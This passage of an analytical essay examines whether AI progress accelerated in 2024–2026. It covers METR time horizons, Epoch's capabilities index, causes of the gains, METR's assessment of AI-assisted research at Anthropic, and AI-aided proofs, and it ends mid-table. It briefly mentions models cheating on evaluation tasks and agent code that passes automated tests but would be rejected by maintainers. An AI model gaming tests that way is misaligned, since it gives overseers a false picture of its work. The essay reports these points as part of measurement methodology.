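2. Pay skilled programmers to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Where there are no reliable times, use an expert's estimate.
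3. Connect the model to tools, let it try each task six times, and check the successes for cheating.
4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

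Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, makes a good example. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its curve crossed 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the rest of the curve:

| Time the task takes a person | Estimated chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
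|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The curve is shallow, so small differences in success rate change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded 55% of the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the curve were just as steep, its horizon would have been about 6 hours 47 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't show that success varies a lot between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

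In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explained why the group measures tasks by how long they take people. Models could already solve olympiad problems that defeat nearly everyone, but they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. By timing people who already have the right expertise, METR hopes to separate the number of steps a task needs from the amount of knowledge it needs. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this groups together tasks of different difficulty. Solving a simple differential equation may take people who know how no longer than multiplying two-digit numbers, though the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein agreed that the question was open.

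### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the doubling time.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
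|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (earliest models not retested) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year. One that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

Part of the apparent speed-up between the two columns came from measuring the same models differently. The revised tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, which made the measured growth between them faster. But growth had also sped up on the original tasks, so the revision cannot explain all of the speed-up.

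Newer models' time horizons soon exceeded what the test could reliably measure. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

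On 20 November 2026, METR published its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR used a set of tasks that included much longer ones, and found a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

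Lee's April article provides a small test of the two trends. He calculated that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. They did so in 2026, as the faster trend implied.

### Objections to the graph

Marcus objects mainly to METR's use of a 50% success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR tested Mythos, he argues that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a graph of tasks that models fail half the time does little to measure. METR replies that time horizons at an 80% success rate have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't publish figures for 99% because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

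The 80% figures did stall for a while. GPT-5 stood at 25 minutes in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes three months later, although the 50% horizon had roughly doubled. The 80% horizon then jumped to about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, according to Naam. The writer Benjamin Todd had estimated 6 hours for Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and named this as a result to watch. The result fell short of his estimate but was about nine times the figure for Opus 4.5. So the 80% horizon is much shorter than the headline 50% horizon, but it has been growing quickly too. A model that succeeds half the time is very useful to a programmer who can easily check the result, but a company that sends the output straight to customers cannot use it.

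A deeper objection is that the vertical axis is arbitrary. Marcus and Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks on which GPT-4's horizon was 30 seconds, and another on which it was 20 minutes. They are right about the level, since METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The trend depends less on the choice of tasks, because METR found similar exponential growth when it applied a rougher version of the method to other fields. Even so, the January revision showed that changing the tasks can alter the doubling time by a fifth.

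The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that they are scored automatically, involve no other people, seldom punish a single mistake and take place in settings that change only when the model acts. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 criteria, and no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Those models are all much older than the ones behind the recent trend, but METR's later work supports his general point. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

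Results on tidy tasks overstate what a model can do in an office, but they overstate the speed of progress only if the gap in performance between tidy and messy work is widening. Naam believes it is, based on success rates inside AI companies.

Witkin also criticizes how METR measured the time people take to complete the tasks. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of the tasks, or about three per task. METR paid people by the hour, which rewards working slowly, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. About a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

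METR says its human task times are probably too long, because the testers were new to each project and someone who already knew the code would be faster. Naam puts the difference at up to tenfold. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, correcting the error would move the models back about a year on the trend. The trend itself would be wrong only if that factor grew with the length of the task. This is hard to rule out, because METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set.

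METR readily accepts the last objection, that its estimates are noisy. Its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 has a range of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR (2026) also reported in March that fixing a mistake in its statistics had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The estimates are noisy because METR has too few tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly everything, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month.

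This noise makes it pointless to argue about whether one model is ahead of the trend, but it affects estimates of a trend over several years much less. METR's range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days since 2023, and 162 to 223 days for the whole period on the original tasks.

### What the ECI adds

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. On MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the best models have scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room left to rise, and companies have stopped reporting them.

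The ECI gets around this by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and, according to Epoch AI, uses at least four scores for each model. The method, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability rating and each benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A program then fits these values to the known scores. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so GPT-4 and a 2026 model can share a scale even if few benchmarks suit both. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

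| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two scores come from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 instead and found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

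Fable 5.2 scores about 7 points above a trend line that starts at o1-mini, climbs 14 points a year and reaches about 167 by November 2026. This puts the model about half a year ahead of the trend. Between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, the record rose by about 19 points a year. Scores near the top do change, though. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also published by Epoch AI, gives Astra 166. If Fable 5.2's score were also 3 points too high, the rate since GPT-5 would be about 17 points a year.

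OpenAI's own version of the index gives a similar rate of progress, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its version than on Epoch AI's, so the difference between 16.4 and 14 doesn't establish that progress has sped up.

Whether a model looks like a leap can also depend on the choice of tests. Todd found that Mythos was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's scale, but on Anthropic's internal version it represented about six months of progress in two months. He suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks. Unreleased models may strengthen the case for a further speed-up, since METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes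 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a jump at Mythos.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful public test for acceleration. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

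| Curve | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant pace |
| Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | A jump and a new pace with reasoning |
| A line with at most one bend | A change of pace at whatever date fits best |
| A line with a logarithmic term | A pace that rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | A pace that rises by the same amount every year |
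| Power law | A pace that rises in proportion to a power of time |
| Exponential | A pace with a part that multiplies by a fixed factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | A score that becomes infinite on a particular date |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so the researchers judged the curves on data they had held back. They fitted each curve to the early models' scores, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, and recorded the error. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test. They also prepared the data in four ways, including using only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies, and checked whether dropping a few points changed which curve predicted best.

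Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two separate lines predicted best overall, and they show a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The study therefore supports the claim that progress sped up, but its results don't distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

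WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line best predicted its scores. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and have no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a change of pace.

Epoch AI warns against generalising from the three positive results. They come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The results are also not independent of each other, because the ECI draws partly on tests of the same skills. The speed-up did not appear on WeirdML, even though it also tests programming, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

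### Why one record can look like three

Suppose the time horizon of successive models starts at 15 minutes and doubles at regular intervals. The logistic curve from METR's method, with β set to 1 for simplicity, gives how often each model would complete a task that takes a person one hour.

| Doublings so far | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 33% |
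| 2 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 3 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 5 | 8 hours | 89% |
| 6 | 16 hours | 94% |

Progress across the same models looks different depending on what is plotted. The hours form a curve that rises steeply, while the number of doublings, which METR's logarithmic graph in effect shows, forms a straight line. Success on the one-hour tasks levels off, with a last increase of only five points.

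The two main public measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, show much the same progress, though the ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon grows exponentially. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI goes with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 130 days, close to the 131 days METR measured for the 50% horizon since 2023.

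Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that because AI capability has no agreed unit, claims that models are "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" may reflect the choice of scale more than the models themselves. A gentle curve in either direction is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. A sudden change of slope is better evidence, because smoothly stretching the axis can straighten a gradual bend but can't remove a sharp break. If new models stopped beating old ones altogether, the line would be flat on every scale.

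Marcus is confident that the doublings will end eventually, and he lists possible causes, including shortages of energy and chips. He calls the opposite belief the "trillion pound baby" fallacy, after an infant who doubles in weight in four months and whose parents expect this to go on until college. The comparison doesn't help predict when the doublings will end, because parents know roughly when a baby's growth will slow from billions of earlier babies, and AI has no similar record.

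A real slowdown would have to show up on tests that the best models still often fail, since scores near 100% have little room to rise. It would also have to affect several companies and last longer than the gap between two releases. If the ECI record keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will go from 174 to about 188 by November 2027. If growth returns to the 6 points a year of models without reasoning, the record will reach 180. Epoch AI's margins of error for a leading model span about 6 points, so half a year of data would barely separate the two rates, and critics of GPT-5 were judging a gap of less than four months.

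## What produced the gains of 2024 to 2026

AI progress sped up in 2024, but developers had changed so many things by then that the speed-up alone doesn't show what caused it. The cause matters for forecasting because some improvements can happen only once, and progress that depends on them will slow when developers have used them up. And if most of the gains came from something other than larger pretraining, advocates of pure scaling were partly wrong, even though capabilities rose about as fast as they had hoped.

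### A flat stretch and a steep fall

The best public evidence on how much pretraining contributed is OpenAI's series of model losses. The loss stayed close to GPT-4's 0.91 until late 2025, then fell to about 0.76 in 2026. OpenAI reports major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss was below 0.8.

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A rough check suggests that the yearly rate rose at least fivefold, since the loss fell by about 0.08 in the three years after GPT-3.5 came out and by about 0.15 in the following year. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss should instead fall more and more slowly as compute grows steadily.

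Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which could have had a large effect on it. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.00, because the same total error would be spread over fewer tokens. A flat line across the change could therefore hide a real improvement. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte instead, since a byte is the same size for everyone.

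The change of tokens came in 2024, so it may explain some of the flat stretch but not the fall two years later. The test data, which is OpenAI's own code, is another possible source of error. If AI wrote some of that code, newer models trained on similar code would predict it better without being more intelligent. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

OpenAI gives most of the credit for the fall to research and compute, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The part that came from compute supports advocates of scaling, while the part that came from research supports people like Ilya Sutskever, who said new ideas had become the bottleneck. OpenAI hasn't said how large each part was.

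Before 2026, most of the gains clearly came from something other than lower loss. On Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, though OpenAI released them 14 months apart. Yet GPT-5.5 Pro scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Pro version uses extra compute on each answer, which accounts for some of the difference. Post-training and better tool use are the most likely sources of the rest.

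### Practice with an automatic marker

Most of the improvement in 2024 and 2025 came from letting models reason for longer and from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check. Epoch AI dates a 40% speed-up in the growth of METR's time horizon to October 2024, a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, though growth in Epoch's own index had already sped up in April.

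In a common version of the training, the model makes 16 attempts at the same mathematics problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Over many problems, habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common because they lead to right answers more often.

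If all 16 attempts fail, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 81% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally, and a better base model has more of those. This fits Jakub Pachocki's view that later training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining created. It also means that pretraining and reinforcement learning make each other more valuable, so their gains don't simply add up.

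Ord calls this training inefficient mainly because it provides so little information. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 30,000 tokens and then receive only a signal of whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question, while a developer pays for training only once. Ord concludes that both sources of improvement are expensive and that developers can't keep multiplying them for long.

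The early gains from reinforcement learning may also have been unusually easy to achieve. Suppose reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 50% of a company's training compute over two years, while total training compute grows fivefold a year. The compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 35-fold a year. Once it makes up half the total, it can hardly outpace the total, so its growth slows to about fivefold a year. By one estimate, xAI had nearly reached the 50% share with Grok 4 in mid-2025.

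Some forecasters therefore expected the fast growth in METR's time horizon to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* put that growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, and it didn't slow that year. But pretraining loss began to fall again at the same time, so a new source of gains may have replaced one that was running out.

Research on how reinforcement learning scales supports part of Ord's argument. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods using more than 400,000 chip-hours. It found that performance followed an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling, which was higher for some methods than for others. With a stable method, the early part of the curve could be used to predict the result of a 100,000 chip-hour run. So developers can plan reinforcement learning much as they plan pretraining, but more compute won't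 take a given method past its ceiling. To go further, they need a better method, a better base model or new problems.

### Better methods and better data

Another part of the gains came from using compute more efficiently. The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The margin of error was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The study covered models from 2012 to 2023, before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about what happened next. Later estimates range from about threefold a year to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold.

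In November 2026, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus said in a personal capacity that compute efficiency appeared to be "one very large component" of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, limiting the size of training runs would slow progress less than it once would have.

Researchers disagree about how much of this efficiency comes from better algorithms. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually compare how much compute an old model and a new one need to reach the same score. If the new model learned from cleaner text, or from step-by-step proofs written by mathematicians, the estimate includes that benefit in algorithmic progress. Some analysts think better data accounts for most of the measured algorithmic progress, and companies reportedly spend billions of dollars a year on material that experts write for them.

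A developer could separate the effects of better data and better algorithms by training the old design on the new data and the new design on the old data. The answer would affect forecasts, because a company can apply a better algorithm to every later model but can replace forum chatter with worked proofs only once. Companies can still keep improving their data by buying expert material for one field after another, and by having models generate new problems wherever a program can check the answers. Progress from data would then continue but vary by field, and would be slowest where good examples are expensive and nobody can check answers automatically.

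### Whether the tools deserve the credit

Gary Marcus attributes much of the improvement to symbolic tools such as code interpreters, which let a model write a short program, run it and use the result. A model with an interpreter can multiply two 12-digit numbers by running code instead of predicting the digits of the answer.

Testing this requires measuring how an old and a new model each perform with and without tools. The success rates below are invented to show the problem.

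| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 15% |
| New model | 40% | 80% |

The tools add 5 points to the old model's score and 40 to the new one's. The new model adds 30 points without tools and 65 with them. Of the 70 points between the worst result and the best, at least 35 appear only when the new model is combined with the tools, and no calculation can assign those points to one or the other. Marcus would be largely right if an old model with new tools did nearly as well as a new model, and largely wrong if new models had improved about as much without tools.

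Several results show large gains without tools. DeepSeek's R1 lasted far longer than DeepSeek-V3 in the addition test run by Sinha and colleagues, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model and neither used an interpreter. Pretraining loss, which doesn't involve tools, also fell sharply in 2026. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before they began solving them. According to Pachocki, the breakthroughs came when the company upgraded the model, though he doesn't say whether the software around it stayed the same.

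WeirdML V2 is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Models can't use outside tools on it, so the result gives Marcus some support. But scores still rose steadily, and a lack of training for such restricted conditions, rather than the absence of tools, could explain why they didn't accelerate.

METR's time horizon can't settle the matter, because METR gives tools to all the models it tests. But the results do rule out the simplest version of the claim, that access to tools is enough, since GPT-4 also had tools and its time horizon was a few minutes.

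Marcus could make a stronger argument about training than about tools. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code relies on symbolic software to check the answers, so even a model that works without tools may owe much of its skill to a symbolic program. This counts against the claim that neural networks alone produced the gains. It is weaker support for the hybrid design Marcus recommends, because after training the network solves new problems without the checker.

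### METR's investigation at Anthropic

By 2026, AI itself was a possible cause of the gains. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of what it spent running AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

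The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

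METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but warns that the figure is uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI's help, the pace would be about 1.18, so AI would account for about 38% of Anthropic's current progress. That share could be anywhere from 18% to 53% if the true pace is between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace.

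AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. CNA reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

METR says its estimate could be too high. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, other causes may have contributed more than METR thinks, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects have grown.

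Readers can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing parts include estimates of how much training had sped up, forecasts for future models, and the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, which would have shown much of what caused the gains. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap.

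Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain from a finding that its research was accelerating. METR has less of a stake. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The result also surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration.

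### From more code to faster progress

Other measures of AI's help in research give much larger numbers because they cover earlier steps in the process. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before AI agents became common. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

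Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided each line is as useful as before, though not everyone at METR agrees. One way to make this inference is with a standard formula from economics, in which research output equals code raised to the power *s*, multiplied by all other work raised to the power 1 − *s*, where *s* is the importance of code. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8^*s*, which is 2.8 if *s* is one half and 2 if *s* is one third. If half the new lines are padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, and the factors fall to 2 and 1.6.

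Anthropic employees give higher estimates. In informal polls, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

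Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking. The author thought this very unlikely, which seems right because a researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

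AI assistance seems to have become important only recently. In spring 2026 Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Anthropic said the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind that spring's jump in scores, came from human research. The people involved had told Anthropic in interviews that they made the advances without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this explanation and adds that more training compute probably contributed too. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. So AI can't have caused most of the speed-up from the start, and the estimate of 80% applies only to the pace in October 2026.

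OpenAI gives automation a smaller role than METR does, but OpenAI was explaining a fall in pretraining loss. METR was explaining a rise in benchmark scores at another company, where AI agents could help with every stage of development.

### Spending and feedback

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have replied to METR that spending explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only whether training compute began to grow *faster*. Compute that kept growing at the old rate would still have contributed to progress throughout. Anthropic could also have bought more data, run more experiments or hired more researchers. Xataka mentions hiring as a possible cause.

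The two explanations also overlap, because AI assistance costs money. A company that runs thousands of agents on its research problems is also spending heavily on chips to run them. If Anthropic's progress sped up because its models became more capable, the effect should last even with a flat budget, but if it sped up because the company ran far more copies of them, further acceleration would need more spending. METR saw Anthropic's figures for spending on agents, so it was in a better position than outsiders to judge.

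Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Two METR researchers and seven other economists worked through simple models of this feedback in a paper that METR (2026) introduced in July. The basic idea is that progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of capability speeds up research by more than it makes the next doubling harder. For example, each doubling might make research 1.5 times as fast but the next doubling 1.3 times as hard. If one doubling then takes 12 months, the next takes 10.4 and the one after that 9. If research becomes only 1.2 times as fast, AI is still speeding up research, but the intervals lengthen to 13 months and then 14.1.

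METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no shortage of data, compute or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

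## How far the gains reach beyond mathematics and code

METR found that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The methods behind the recent gains may be producing general ability that shows up first in mathematics and code, or they may be producing mastery of tasks that a program can check and much less ability at anything else. Marcus leans towards the second view, and sees no evidence that Claude Mythos was an important step towards broad superintelligence.

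Success in one field, such as mathematics, is a fair guide to a person's other abilities but a weaker guide to a model's. Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term "jagged intelligence" for AI's uneven abilities, wrote in 2024 that many human abilities improve together from birth to adulthood. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* describes a software engineer who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. A few months earlier, AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

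### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, and the hypothesis implies that the count of primes up to N differs from the best simple estimate by not much more than the square root of N.

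Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The checking is done by a small program called the kernel, which applies basic rules of logic. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and independent mathematicians ran more than one checker on the proof, so an error could have got through only if every checker they used had bugs.

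In a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He was trying to combine two different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. From there, he says, Claude far outpaced him. They needed a substitute for a step in an older proof of a related theorem, because that step has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. They considered chaining constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a length for the chain that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Because Alpöge, an expert, chose the direction, Claude might not have found the proof without him.

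The proof is also an extreme case of a verifiable task. If Claude had made one uncaught mistake per million lines, the code would contain about 17 errors. Lean rejects every faulty step, so Claude could correct each one before going on.

### What the mathematics settles

This proof is less likely to have been luck because it came after six months of other results. OpenAI's models had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in October the company released more than 700 results at once. The models still failed more often than they succeeded. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and Retraction Watch counted solutions or progress on 372.

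FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original, unpublished problems, gives a more systematic measure. When Epoch AI introduced it in late 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest ones for at least several years. Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

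These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. They also refute LeCun's 2024 view that such models are no good at mathematics, though he had dropped it before the Riemann proof. Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account suggests that the proof makes such a connection, but the proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say how much of it is new.

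The proof doesn't refute other sceptical claims. It doesn't show that Claude learns efficiently, which is Chollet's test of intelligence, or that it understands physical objects, which is LeCun's. Marcus can point out that a symbolic program checked every line. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees the proof as a grave warning, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test." The newsletter Understanding AI says models might solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, which would be consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction.

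### OpenAI's record of everyday research work

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how agents do at work that nobody designed as a test. Its researchers give coding agents jobs throughout the day, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish them on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied widely with the kind of work:

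| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
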